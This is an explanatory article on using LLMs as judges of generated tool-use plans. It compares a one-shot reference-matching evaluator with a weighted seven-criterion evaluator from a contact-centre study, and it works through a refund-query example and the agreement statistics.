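# LLM judges of generated plans: one-shot and metric-wise evaluators compared

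## What a judge of plans is asked to do

A large language model (LLM) with access to tools, such as a database and a search engine, can work on a task too big for a single reply by first writing a plan. The plan is an ordered list of steps, each with a tool, an instruction for that tool and a list of the earlier steps whose results it needs. Other software then carries out the steps. Developers need to know which model to use as the planner, the model that writes the plan, and whether a given plan is worth running. Many now use another LLM, the judge, to grade plans.

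Judges of plans come in two main designs. A one-shot evaluator makes a single call to compare the whole plan with a reference plan, which people have checked and treat as the best answer, and returns one overall rating. A metric-wise evaluator makes a separate call for each of several criteria and adds up the scores with fixed weights. The two can rate the same plan differently and can differ on which planners are best. These differences come partly from the designs and partly from the job itself, because judging a plan is harder than grading an answer.

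### Why a plan is harder to grade than an answer

A judge usually reads a plan before any of it has run. The database query in step 1 might time out, or the search in step 2 might find nothing, and the judge can't tell from the text. Some evaluations withhold the results on purpose. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judge of plan quality receives only the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan, with an instruction to ignore anything that happened afterwards. It grades whether the plan was a good strategy when the planner wrote it. That seems fair, but it doesn't measure success, since a sensible plan can fail for reasons that no reader could have foreseen.

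The difficulty is specific to planners that commit to a whole plan before acting. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men et al., 2025) calls this open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, the model picks each action after seeing the results of the previous ones, so there may never be a complete plan to grade in advance.

The steps also depend on one another. A wrong filter in step 1 spoils every later step that uses its output, even if those steps are worded faultlessly, whereas one wrong fact in a list of ten leaves the other nine unaffected. A judge that checks each step separately and counts the bad ones can therefore underestimate the damage. It can also overestimate it, since a clumsy step may not harm the final answer if nothing else uses its output.

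A task often has more than one good plan. Two planners can fetch the same data in a different order, or one can do in three steps what the other does in one. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) allows for this when it compares generated plans with human ones. It counts a human step as a perfect match if one generated step corresponds to it, as a partial match if a generated step covers only some of it, as decomposed if the planner split it into several finer steps, and as missing otherwise. A cruder comparison would treat the split step as an error. Judging from a reference plan always involves a decision about how far a good plan may differ from it.

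### When a program can do the grading

A plan doesn't need a judge if someone has written down every possible state of the world, every action, and what each action does to the state. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, a planning problem has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁, and each action changes the state by the rule *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). The plan is correct if the last state, *s*ₙ, is a goal state, which a program can check by working through the actions.

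The standard language for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates it with a truck in Paris and a package bound for London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload. The "drive" action has the precondition that the two cities are connected, so a plan that uses a nonexistent road fails at that step. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses each action, tests its preconditions against the current state, and verifies at the end that the goal holds.

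This kind of checking deals with all three difficulties. The program simulates the run, carries the effects of each step forward to the next, and accepts any plan that reaches the goal, whether or not anyone had thought of it before. It can also check plans so long that a human reader would give up. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator called VAL, and one of the valid plans, from OpenAI's GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of their 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program.

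Most of the plans that businesses want from language models don't come with a formal task description that a program could check them against. Somebody would have to write one first, and Cao and colleagues describe that work as laborious and dependent on experts, with a risk that one small modelling error makes the whole planning attempt fail. For many tasks it is hard to see what the formal description would be. If a manager wants to know why customers are unhappy, there is no goal state that a program could test for. Programs can still check the structure of a free-text plan, for instance that no step depends on a later one. But a person or a language model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense for its tool, and whether the steps together would answer the question.

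### A short history of LLM judging

Language models have been used as readers of this kind since about 2023. Before that, automatic grading of free text relied mostly on measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that an output shares with a reference text. These measures take little computation but do badly on open-ended tasks, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recount in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*. In 2023 several groups tried strong language models as graders instead, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". They compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers with those of 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result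 did a lot to make LLM judges respectable, but it was about chat answers and does not necessarily hold for plans.

### The contact-centre study

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) provides the fullest comparison of the two designs on plans. It tests a one-shot and a metric-wise evaluator on plans from the same fourteen planners. The setting is Observe.AI, which makes software for contact centres, where agents handle customers' calls, chats and emails. Managers ask the system questions about those conversations, and a planner must break each question into steps for three tools.

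The first tool, T2S (text-to-SQL), turns an instruction into a database query, runs it and summarises the result in words. It suits counts, trends and agents' quality scores, but cannot follow changes during a call, such as a customer's mood. The second tool, RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), searches and analyses call transcripts, so it can answer questions about wording and mood. For broad questions, it looks only at a sample of around 200 conversations. The third tool, a language model, merges or reformats what the other two return. The database and the transcripts overlap, so the best plan for some questions uses both.

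Step *k* of a plan is a triple (*t*ₖ, *p*ₖ, *D*ₖ): the tool, the instruction and the set of earlier steps it depends on. *D*ₖ may contain only numbers from 1 to *k* − 1, which rules out circular dependencies and lets software run independent steps at the same time. The planner writes the plan in JSON, a common data format. When an instruction needs an earlier step's output, the planner writes that step's number in brackets, so "(1)" stands for the output of step 1. Each dependency therefore appears in both *D*ₖ and the instruction, and a planner can get one right and the other wrong.

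The benchmark has 600 queries. Nathan and colleagues used 20 to write prompts and 80 to tune and validate the evaluators, and kept 500 for testing the planners. The queries vary in whether their answers are measurable or need interpretation, and in whether they make one request or several. Their source is not entirely clear, because the paper attributes them to real Observe.AI customers in one place and to GPT-4o in another. Both could be true if GPT-4o wrote new queries from customers' examples, since its prompt did include examples.

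The number of test queries is also uncertain. The one-shot evaluator put 49.75% of the best planner's plans in its top two grades, but no whole number of plans out of 500 gives that percentage. 98 out of 197 does, and nearly all the other percentages in the same table also fit a total of 197. The one-shot results are therefore probably based on about 200 queries, so differences of a few points between planners deserve little weight.

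The planners are models from 2024 and 2025:

- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku
- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o3-mini
- Amazon's Nova Pro, Nova Lite and Nova Micro
- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and three smaller or older Llama 3 models

Each planner wrote plans under two prompts, one with ordinary examples and one whose examples showed a weak plan improving over several revisions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for both evaluators, so it also graded its own plans. These planners are well behind current ones, so their absolute scores are mostly of historical interest. The comparison between evaluators should stay useful longer, because both used the same judge on the same planners.

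### A running example

Nathan and colleagues follow the plan for one query from first draft to reference version. The query is "What are customers most unhappy about in refund-related calls longer than 30 minutes?" The first draft has two steps, given here with slightly shortened instructions.

| Step | Tool | Instruction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database query | Fetch the IDs of interactions with a refund-related reason and a duration over 30 minutes | – |
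| 2 | Transcript search | For the interactions in (1): what are customers most unhappy about? | 1 |

The reference plan has four.

| Step | Tool | Instruction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database query | Fetch the IDs of calls with a refund-related reason and a duration over 30 minutes | – |
| 2 | Transcript search | For the calls in (1): what are customers most unhappy about? | 1 |
| 3 | Database query | For the calls in (1): what are customers most unhappy about? | 1 |
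| 4 | Synthesis | Combine (2) and (3) to answer the query | 2, 3 |

The plans differ in two substantive ways. The reference plan searches both the database and the transcripts for answers to the same question, because the database records reasons for contact that also bear on unhappiness, and it adds a fourth step to merge the answers. Steps 2 and 3 can run in parallel once step 1 has finished. The other difference is that the first plan fetches "interactions", which in this company's data can include chats and emails, while the query is about calls. An automatic revision process added the two extra steps but left "interactions" in place, and a human annotator corrected it.

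The example is useful because it is short but awkward to judge. The wrong word is in step 1, so the mistake affects every later step. A reasonable person could defend the two-step plan, at least with the word corrected, because transcripts are the natural place to look for what upset people.

### How to measure agreement

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its grades with those of people or of another judge. They mostly use three statistics to do this.

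Percent agreement is the share of items that two graders label the same way. In one part of the contact-centre study, two annotators independently picked the best of three question-answering systems for each of 80 queries. They agreed on 66 of the 80, or 82.5%.

Some of those matches will happen by chance, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the same two annotators, κ was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.44, since (0.825 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.69.

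Nathan and colleagues found 90.9% agreement (κ = 0.82) between two annotators who labelled plans one criterion at a time, and 86.4% agreement (weighted κ = 0.74) for overall ratings on a seven-point scale. The two kappas are not strictly comparable, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, but people, too, seem to find it somewhat harder to agree on an overall verdict.

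Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares orderings instead of labels. It is 1 when two judges rank the planners in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. If two judges rank four planners identically except that they swap the top two, ρ is 0.8. Because ρ ignores the scores themselves, a judge that gave every plan exactly ten points less than another judge would have a rank correlation of 1 with it but a percent agreement of 0.

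## The one-shot evaluator: one verdict from a comparison with the reference plan

The one-shot evaluator is a single long prompt, which Nathan and colleagues send to Claude Sonnet 4 once for each plan. A fixed part describes the plan format and the three tools, then explains what to measure and how to turn the measurements into a rating. The prompt then gives the manager's query, the planner's plan, the reference plan and a few worked examples. The judge must reply in JSON, with a block of reasoning and a block of scores. It runs at temperature 0, which makes its replies as repeatable as possible.

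The rating should depend mainly on how many steps the plan shares with the reference plan, so the criteria for treating two steps as the same can greatly affect the rating.

### When two steps match

Two steps match only if they have the same tool, format, placeholders and dependencies, and their instructions have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. Placeholders are bracketed references. For example, "(1)" stands for an earlier step's output, while others stand for the manager's original question or an earlier step's tool name or instruction text.

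This rule is all-or-nothing, so a step with the right tool and a perfect instruction but one wrong dependency earns no more than a step that is wrong in every respect. *Beyond ReAct* (2025) also compares plans with reference plans, but it uses separate sets of scores for the choice of tools and the dependencies, so a wrong dependency doesn't reduce the credit for the right tool. A developer can see from these scores which kind of mistake a planner makes, which a count of fully matched steps doesn't show.

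Nathan and colleagues also tell the judge that a step is incorrect if it does the work of several reference steps at once, because their transcript search often gives incomplete answers to combined requests and a complicated database query can time out. The prompt has no rule for the opposite case, in which the planner splits one reference step into two. On a literal reading, neither half matches, because neither means the same as the whole step. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* has a separate category for such splits, but here they look like ordinary errors.

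### From matched steps to a rating

Let *n* be the number of steps in the plan, *n*\* the number in the reference plan and *m* the number of matches. The three main measures are then:

- precision, the share of the plan's steps that appear in the reference plan: *P* = *m* / *n*
- recall, the share of the reference plan's steps that appear in the plan: *R* = *m* / *n*\*
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*m* / (*n* + *n*\*)

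The prompt mentions seven dimensions but lists six, and its definition of "F1 Score" repeats the one for recall. Claude Sonnet 4 can surely define an F1 score correctly, so the error may do no harm, but a judge that followed the text literally would rate plans on recall alone.

The other three measures concern the plan by itself: the percentages of its steps with the correct format, correct dependencies and correct placeholders. A wrong dependency can therefore count twice, once because it prevents a match and once in the percentage for dependencies. Nathan and colleagues don't specify how much these percentages should move the final rating. Their thresholds mention only F1:

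| Rating | F1 |
|---|---|
| Extremely Good | above 95% |
| Very Good | above 85% |
| Good | above 75% |
| Acceptable | above 60% |
| Bad | above 45% |
| Very Bad | above 30% |
| Extremely Bad | 30% or less |

In the paper's main text, they describe this table as a fixed mapping from F1 to rating. In the prompt the judge received, they call the thresholds guidelines and allow the final rating to be "subjective", though still based strictly on the six measures.

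A plan that isn't valid JSON is rated "Extremely Bad" whatever its steps contain. Some penalty makes sense, because software can't run a plan it can't read. But a missing bracket, which a repair program might fix quickly, puts an otherwise perfect plan in the same tier as one that gets nothing right.

The judge does all the matching and arithmetic itself. Before scoring, a small program checks only that each step depends on earlier steps and that the dependencies contain no loops. Nathan and colleagues describe no check that the judge's F1 follows from its matches, or that its rating follows from its F1.

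### What one mistake costs

Under this formula, how much a mistake lowers the score depends heavily on the plan's length. The figures below come from applying the formula by hand and don't appear in the paper. They compare a plan with one wrong step to a plan missing one step, assuming every other step still matches.

| Steps in the reference plan | One step wrong | One step missing |
|---|---|---|
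| 2 | 50% (Bad) | 67% (Acceptable) |
| 4 | 75% (Acceptable) | 86% (Very Good) |
| 6 | 83% (Good) | 91% (Very Good) |

A single error makes a two-step plan "Bad" and a six-step plan "Good". A four-step plan with one error gets 75%, just short of "Good", which requires more than 75%. If a plan is as long as the reference plan and has an error, it needs at least seven steps to reach "Very Good" and at least 21 to reach "Extremely Good". The reference plans in the benchmark have at most 15 steps, so a plan of equal length must match its reference perfectly to be "Extremely Good".

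A wrong step lowers the score more than a missing step because it reduces both precision and recall, while a missing step reduces only recall. With four reference steps, the difference is two tiers. Merging two of the four steps into one gives a three-step plan with two matches, for an F1 of 4/7, or 57% ("Bad"). Splitting one step into two gives a five-step plan with three matches, for an F1 of 6/9, or 67% ("Acceptable").

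Every step also has the same weight, however many later steps depend on it.

Step numbering can also affect the score. If a generated plan adds one step to the start of the four-step reference plan for the refund query, such as a database query that counts all refund-related calls, the original steps become steps 2 to 5. They do the same work, but the transcript search now depends on step 2 instead of step 1, and the final synthesis depends on steps 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. If the judge compares the steps that the numbers refer to, all four original steps match and F1 is 8/9, or 89% ("Very Good"). If it compares the numbers themselves, only the first data-fetching step matches, because it has no dependencies, and F1 is 2/9, or 22% ("Extremely Bad"). The prompt contains no instruction on this point. A strong model will probably read the numbers in context most of the time, but we can't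 tell from the published ratings whether it did.

### Scoring the running example

The match rule leaves the judge a lot of discretion, as the two-step draft for the refund query shows. The draft's second step, the transcript search, is the same as in the reference plan, but its first step fetches "interactions" where the reference plan fetches "calls". The judge has to decide whether that is a match.

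The prompt supports both answers. One line requires the "exact same semantics", which the steps don't have, since interactions can include chats and emails as well as calls. Another line requires only that the instructions be semantically similar and have the same intent, which the steps could reasonably be said to satisfy. The guidelines for the human annotators are clearer, requiring "interaction" by default but "call" if the query uses that word, as this one does.

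If the first step matches, then *m* = 2, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. F1 is 4/6, or 67%, and the plan is "Acceptable". If one word keeps it from matching, then *m* = 1, F1 is 2/6, or 33%, and the plan is "Very Bad", two tiers lower.

Nathan and colleagues report a one-shot score of 81.5 for this draft, with the rating "Good". No number of matching steps can produce that score, because a two-step plan and a four-step reference plan can only have an F1 of 0%, 33% or 67%. A plain average of the six measures doesn't produce it either, as it would be about 86 if the first step matches and 68 if it doesn't. The paper also gives the finished four-step plan 98 in one column and 100 in another, although two four-step plans can only have an F1 of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

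In this example, the rating is one tier above what the lenient reading of the rule gives and three above what the strict reading gives. The judge most likely based the score on the plan as a whole instead of applying the formula, which the permission to be subjective would make easier. The printed figures may also be only illustrative, and one example can't show how often the judge departs from the formula. But it does show that a decimal score need not be the result of a calculation, even when the prompt contains many definitions.

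Other work has found that judges depart from their instructions in similar ways. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares LLM and expert grades for students' mathematics. In two of its example cases, the judge identifies the student's key error but still gives too many marks, which suggests that judges have more trouble applying the marking scheme than spotting mistakes. A judge of the refund plan could likewise notice the word "interactions" and still accept it. In some error cases from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), judges overlook explicit requirements or add their own. One judge rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric required something else.

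The labels on a scale can affect a judge's verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their definitions, and the change affected every judge it tested to some degree. That experiment concerned numbers, but a phrase like "Extremely Bad" may also have associations that conflict with a threshold of 30%.

### Letting a program do the counting

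A program can do much of this work. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) computes F1 entirely in code. The code converts each step's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pairs the steps of the two plans whose lists are most similar, if the similarity is at least 0.8. It then translates the generated plan's dependencies into the reference plan's numbering, discards paired steps whose connections differ, and counts the rest. Because the code pairs the steps before it compares their connections, renumbering alone does not lower F1.

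The one-shot judge, GPT-4o, scored the same plans. It received the task, the reference plan and the altered plan, and gave a score from 0 to 5. The test set had 4,973 reference plans, mostly for household and how-to tasks. The altered plans had a controlled share of steps removed, merged or reworded. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the plan | Grader | 10% of steps | 30% of steps | 50% of steps |
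|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed | Judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | F1 from code | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Steps merged | Judge | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| | F1 from code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Steps reworded | Judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | F1 from code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The judge was much better than the code at recognising reworded steps. The code missed some of them because their similarity fell below 0.8, and when half the steps were reworded, 59% of plans lost points although nothing of substance had changed. The code was better at handling missing steps. F1 fell steadily as more steps were removed, while the judge gave almost the same scores to plans missing 30% of their steps as to plans missing half.

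Kanda and colleagues never asked the judge to compute F1, so its lower scores are not arithmetic errors. Their rubric gives 4 for one minor missing step and 2 for several missing key steps, which also explains part of the flattening. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. Still, the results suggest having a language model decide which steps correspond and a program compute F1 and look up the tier, though neither study tests that combination.

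Using a program to check format is easier to justify, since any JSON parser can check whether a plan is valid JSON. *RubricEval* (2026) tested four judges on instruction-following tasks and found that format structure was consistently difficult for all four. It suggests rule-based checks instead.

### Agreement with human labels

Nathan and colleagues validated the one-shot evaluator on 80 plans, one for each validation query. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rating as the human annotators on 73 plans, and GPT-5, which they tried as an alternative judge, did so on 72. They summarise the agreement as a macro F1, calculated here over ratings instead of steps. For each tier, precision is the fraction of plans the judge placed there that the humans also placed there, and recall is the fraction of plans the humans placed there that the judge also placed there. The macro F1 averages the F1 scores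 of the seven tiers, and is 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.88 for GPT-5.

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on "Very Good", with an F1 of 0.85, followed by "Acceptable" and "Extremely Good", both at 0.89. GPT-5 did worst on "Very Bad", with an F1 of 0.67. It gave that label to five of the seven plans that humans had rated "Very Bad" and to three other plans. Each tier contains only 7 to 19 plans, so one or two labels can change these scores a lot.

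When Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the human ratings, it was usually too generous, often by two tiers or more. It matched every human "Good" and "Extremely Good", but it also gave "Very Good" to three plans and "Extremely Good" to two plans that humans had rated differently. From the published counts, at least four of those five plans must have had a human rating of "Acceptable" or lower. The "Good" for the refund draft fits this pattern. GPT-5 tended to rate plans too low, as it did in at least five of its eight disagreements.

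Agreement on 73 of 80 plans is still high, but the annotators were applying the judge's rule rather than their own idea of quality. They estimated precision, recall and F1 against the reference plan and used the same thresholds as the judge. The result therefore shows that the judge mostly reached the same rating as people following the rule, but not that the rule measures how good a plan is. An annotator who thought the two-step refund plan was sensible would still have had to call it "Acceptable" at best.

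Each test plan was also the last recorded version before the reference plan in a series of revisions, so it probably shared much of its wording with the reference. This makes steps easier to match than when another model writes the plan from scratch, as the fourteen planners did. Yet the annotators put 32 of the 80 test plans in the three lowest tiers. Either the last revision was often large, or the strict match rule produced low scores for small edits.

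It is also unclear how independent the test was, because Nathan and colleagues describe the 80 queries in one place as material for tuning the evaluators and in another as held-out data. If they adjusted the prompt until the evaluator agreed with these labels, agreement on new plans would probably be somewhat lower.

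## The metric-wise evaluator: seven scores and a weighted sum

The metric-wise evaluator checks a plan for seven kinds of fault instead of measuring its overall similarity to the reference plan. Nathan and colleagues send each plan to Claude Sonnet 4 seven times, with a different prompt for each kind of fault. Each prompt defines the fault, gives a few worked examples, and asks for an explanation followed by a score. The plan's total score, out of 100, is a weighted sum of the seven scores.

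| Criterion | Points | What the judge receives, according to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | Plan, reference plan, tool descriptions |
| Format | 20 | Plan |
| Step executability | 15 | Plan, reference plan |
| Query adherence | 15 | Plan, query and probably the reference plan |
| Dependencies | 10 | Plan |
| Redundancy | 10 | Plan |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | Plan, reference plan, tool descriptions |

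The first four criteria make up "effectiveness", which is about whether the plan would work. The other three make up "efficiency".

For every criterion except query adherence, the judge counts violations and returns the number of steps minus the number of violations. If a plan has *n* steps and *v* violations, and the criterion is worth *w* points, the plan earns *w* × (*n* − *v*) / *n*. Format is worth 20 points, so a four-step plan with one format violation gets 20 × 3/4 = 15. For query adherence, which is worth 15 points, the judge scores the whole plan 0, 0.5 or 1, so the plan earns 0, 7.5 or 15 points.

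The paper's appendix instead describes each step as either passing or failing, which changes the score when one step has several faults. A one-step plan with two violations would score −1 under the format prompt but 0 under the appendix's description.

### What counts as a violation

A step violates **tool-prompt alignment** if its instruction requires something its tool can't do. Examples are querying the database for how a customer's mood changed during a call, or using the transcript search to filter calls by duration. If even one part of an instruction is beyond the tool, the whole step fails.

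**Format.** The plan must be valid JSON, and each step that depends on another must contain the right placeholder. Writing "(1, 2)" instead of "(1) and (2)" is a violation. An instruction that mentions the manager's question must also include the placeholder for it. Invalid JSON seems to count as a single violation, so a four-step plan that software can't parse might lose only 5 of its 100 points.

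**Step executability.** The judge assumes that the tool is suitable and decides whether it could carry out the instruction in one go. The transcript search should get only one request at a time. The judge considers a database step too complex if it contains more than three phrases about reasons for calls, events during calls or quality scores. Synthesis steps are exempt, so adding one raises the score. A plan with one overcomplicated step out of two earns 7.5 points, and the same plan with an extra synthesis step earns 10.

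For **query adherence**, the judge assumes that every step runs perfectly and decides whether the final output would answer the question. A plan that fetches "interactions" when the manager asked about "calls" should lose points. A score of 0.5 covers everything between a perfect plan and an irrelevant one, so a plan that ignores half the question can lose the same 7.5 points as one that includes a few emails along with the calls.

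**Dependencies.** A violation is a step whose dependency list includes a wrong step or omits a required one. The prompt restricts the judge to these lists, but the appendix also penalises wrong or missing placeholders, which are already format violations. A four-step plan with one missing placeholder loses 5 points under the prompts and 7.5 under the appendix. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies overlapping criteria as a common fault in rubrics, since a single error can lose points under several of them.

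A plan violates the **redundancy** metric when a database step repeats a filter that an earlier step already applied, which can slow the query, or when a step's output never reaches the final answer.

**Tool-usage completeness.** The judge checks whether the reference plan gives the same instruction to two tools, as steps 2 and 3 do in the refund example. If so, a plan with only one of those steps has a violation, but a plan with neither has none, so a planner that skips that part of the question gets full marks. This may be why Llama 3.2 1B, by far the weakest planner overall, had the highest average on this criterion (8.84 out of 10) when its prompt contained ordinary examples.

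### Which criteria use the reference plan

Nathan and colleagues describe all seven criteria as reference-based. But according to the printed prompts for format, dependencies and redundancy, the judge receives only the plan. The query-adherence prompt mentions a reference plan in its first sentence but doesn't list one in its description of the input.

The published prompts may not be the final versions. The paper reports validation results with and without a reference plan for every criterion, and the results differ slightly even for these three, so some version of each prompt probably included the reference plan. If the judge saw only the generated plan, it could check dependencies and redundancy only for internal consistency. For example, it could detect that step 4 ignores step 3, but not that the plan lacks a necessary step.

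### A criterion that applies to few queries

A larger problem is that the paper gives conflicting rules for tool-usage completeness. The metric's prompt awards full marks when the reference plan has no pair of matching steps, but elsewhere Nathan and colleagues say such queries get no score. The published averages fit the second rule, and most are consistent with averaging over about 41 of the roughly 200 queries.

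These scores don't fit the step formula. With the prompt that showed plans improving over several revisions, Amazon's Nova Lite averaged 1.46 out of 10, but under the formula a plan with one violation gets at least 5 unless it has only one step. The judge probably gave many plans 0 for lacking one of the two steps, whatever their length.

This affects the rankings because a planner's overall score is the sum of its seven averages, so up to 10 points depend on about a fifth of the queries. With the same prompt, Nova Micro scored 4.3 points more than Claude Sonnet 4 on the other six criteria combined. But it scored 1.59 for completeness, compared with 8.54 for Claude Sonnet 4, and so finished 2.6 points behind overall.

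### How the weights were learned

Nathan and colleagues themselves allotted 70 points to effectiveness and 30 to efficiency. They used the validation queries only to divide the points within each group.

For each query, they took the last three plans in its series of revisions. The reference plan is the best, the plan before it is second best, and the one before that is third. The total score should reproduce this order, although individual criteria need not. If *s*ₘ(*P*) is plan *P*'s score on criterion *m*, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and *w*ₘ is that criterion's weight, the total is *S*(*P*) = Σ *w*ₘ*s*ₘ(*P*). Every query then adds two constraints:

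- *S*(best) ≥ *S*(second) + γ
- *S*(second) ≥ *S*(third) + γ

Here γ is a margin shared by all queries. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 70 in one group and 30 in the other. Finding the weights that maximise γ is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly.

The refund query illustrates the constraints. Its last three versions are the two-step draft, a four-step plan that still fetches "interactions", and the reference plan, which gets full marks. If the judge notices that "interactions" is the wrong word, the four-step plan loses half its points for query adherence. The draft loses the same points and half its points for completeness. With the final weights, the gaps between consecutive plans are 7.5 and 5 points, so γ could be at most 5.

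But if the judge overlooks the word, the best two plans tie on all seven criteria. No weights can then separate them, so γ can't be above 0 for the whole dataset, no matter how clear the other queries are.

The paper includes a version of the program that tolerates some violated constraints at a penalty, but Nathan and colleagues used a grid search in practice. The search tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one that satisfies the most constraints, using the median gap to break ties. This is more robust because one bad label affects only one or two constraints. The researchers then rounded the result to the weights in the table above.

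The final weights are all within 2.5 points of an even split of each budget, which would give 17.5 points to each effectiveness criterion and 10 to each efficiency criterion. Nathan and colleagues don't report the weights before rounding or how many constraints the weights satisfied, so it is hard to tell how strongly the data favoured these weights.

### How much the weights matter

To test the weights, Nathan and colleagues ranked the fourteen planners again with equal weights for all seven criteria, and then with ten random sets of weights that kept the 70/30 split. The table gives the rank correlation of each new ranking with the original.

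| Alternative weights | Prompt with revision examples | Prompt with ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.934 | 0.894 |
| Random, highest | 0.947 | 0.873 |
| Random, median | 0.890 | 0.842 |
| Random, lowest | 0.736 | 0.503 |

Most reasonable weights thus give a similar ranking, but the 0.503 shows that some weights within the same budget change it considerably. This is unsurprising for the ordinary examples, where the top seven planners are within 1.3 points of one another, so their order means little under any weights.

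The equal-weight comparison changed how completeness is counted as well as the weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published equal-weight score, with revision examples, is 77.0, but the plain average of its seven scores is 85.0 out of 100. The lower figure results from counting completeness as 0 for every query to which it doesn't apply. Plain averages give correlations of about 0.97 and 0.95, so the rankings are somewhat more stable than the paper reports.

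The test doesn't show that the weights are right. All the rankings use the same seven scores, so any mistake the judge makes affects every ranking. Averages over many queries also can't show whether the total ranks two plans for the same query correctly, which is what the weights were meant to do.

Research on other kinds of text suggests that better weights help individual comparisons a little. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time and derived separate weights for each user request. They used the weighted scores to predict which of two answers people preferred. On six benchmarks, accuracy was 1.6% to 5.8% higher, in relative terms, than with equal weights. On one of them, RubricBench, it rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. The contact-centre evaluator uses the same weights for every query, even though completeness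 matters for some queries and is irrelevant to most.

Weights learned from labelled data can also help. Fan, Wu and colleagues (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026) measured how often a weighted sum put a group of answers in exactly the right order. Learned weights did better than equal ones in nine of ten settings, usually by less than two percentage points. The benchmark's own weights, meant to reflect importance, did worse than equal ones in four settings and made no difference in two. Fan and colleagues caution that learned weights need labelled data and tend to overfit.

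They also show that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Suppose a judge scores answers that meet one criterion much higher than answers that don't, but separates them only slightly on another criterion. The first criterion will affect the total more, even if both have the same weight. They measure a criterion's influence as *w*ₖΔₖ, where *w*ₖ is its weight and Δₖ is the difference between the judge's average scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't.

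A similar effect appears in the contact-centre scores. With revision examples, and leaving out Llama 3.2 1B, the planners' average scores range from 8.4 to 9.8 for dependencies and from 1.5 to 8.5 for completeness. Both criteria are worth 10 points, but the range for completeness is about five times as wide. It is almost as wide as the range for format, which is worth twice as many points.

### Scoring the running example

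The two-step draft for the refund query is easy to score by hand.

| Criterion | Score under the rules | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | 15 |
| Format | 20 | 20 |
| Step executability | 15 | 7.5 |
| Query adherence | 7.5 or 15 | 12 |
| Dependencies | 10 | 10 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 10 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **87.5 or 95** | **79.5** |

Both tools suit their instructions, and neither instruction is too complex. The second step depends on the first and has the right placeholder. The draft has one completeness violation, the lack of a matching database step, which leaves 5 of the 10 points. Only the query adherence score is in doubt, because a strict judge would deduct half the points for "interactions" and a lenient one would deduct nothing.

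The published total is 8 points below the strict score and 15.5 below the lenient one. The rules can't produce two of the individual scores. Alignment received 15 points, but a two-step plan can only earn 0, 10 or 20. The 12 points for query adherence amount to a score of 0.8, which the appendix doesn't allow. The prompt is looser than the appendix and lists 0, 0.5 and 1 as "some possible scores", which may have led the judge to choose another.

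The 7.5 for executability is possible if one of the two steps was too complex. But the finished plan, which received full marks for executability and alignment, contains both steps, with only "interactions" changed to "calls" in the first. Adding two other steps can't have made the original ones simpler or better suited to their tools.

The figures, like the one-shot score for the same draft, may be only illustrative. If they are real, the judge departed from its instructions even with separate prompts, but the separate prompts made the departures easier to find because a reader can compare each score with the rule for that metric.

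### What ordinary code could check

Some of these judgments don't need a language model. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes criteria that are hard to judge reliably, such as tone, from criteria where the decision is nearly deterministic, such as format.

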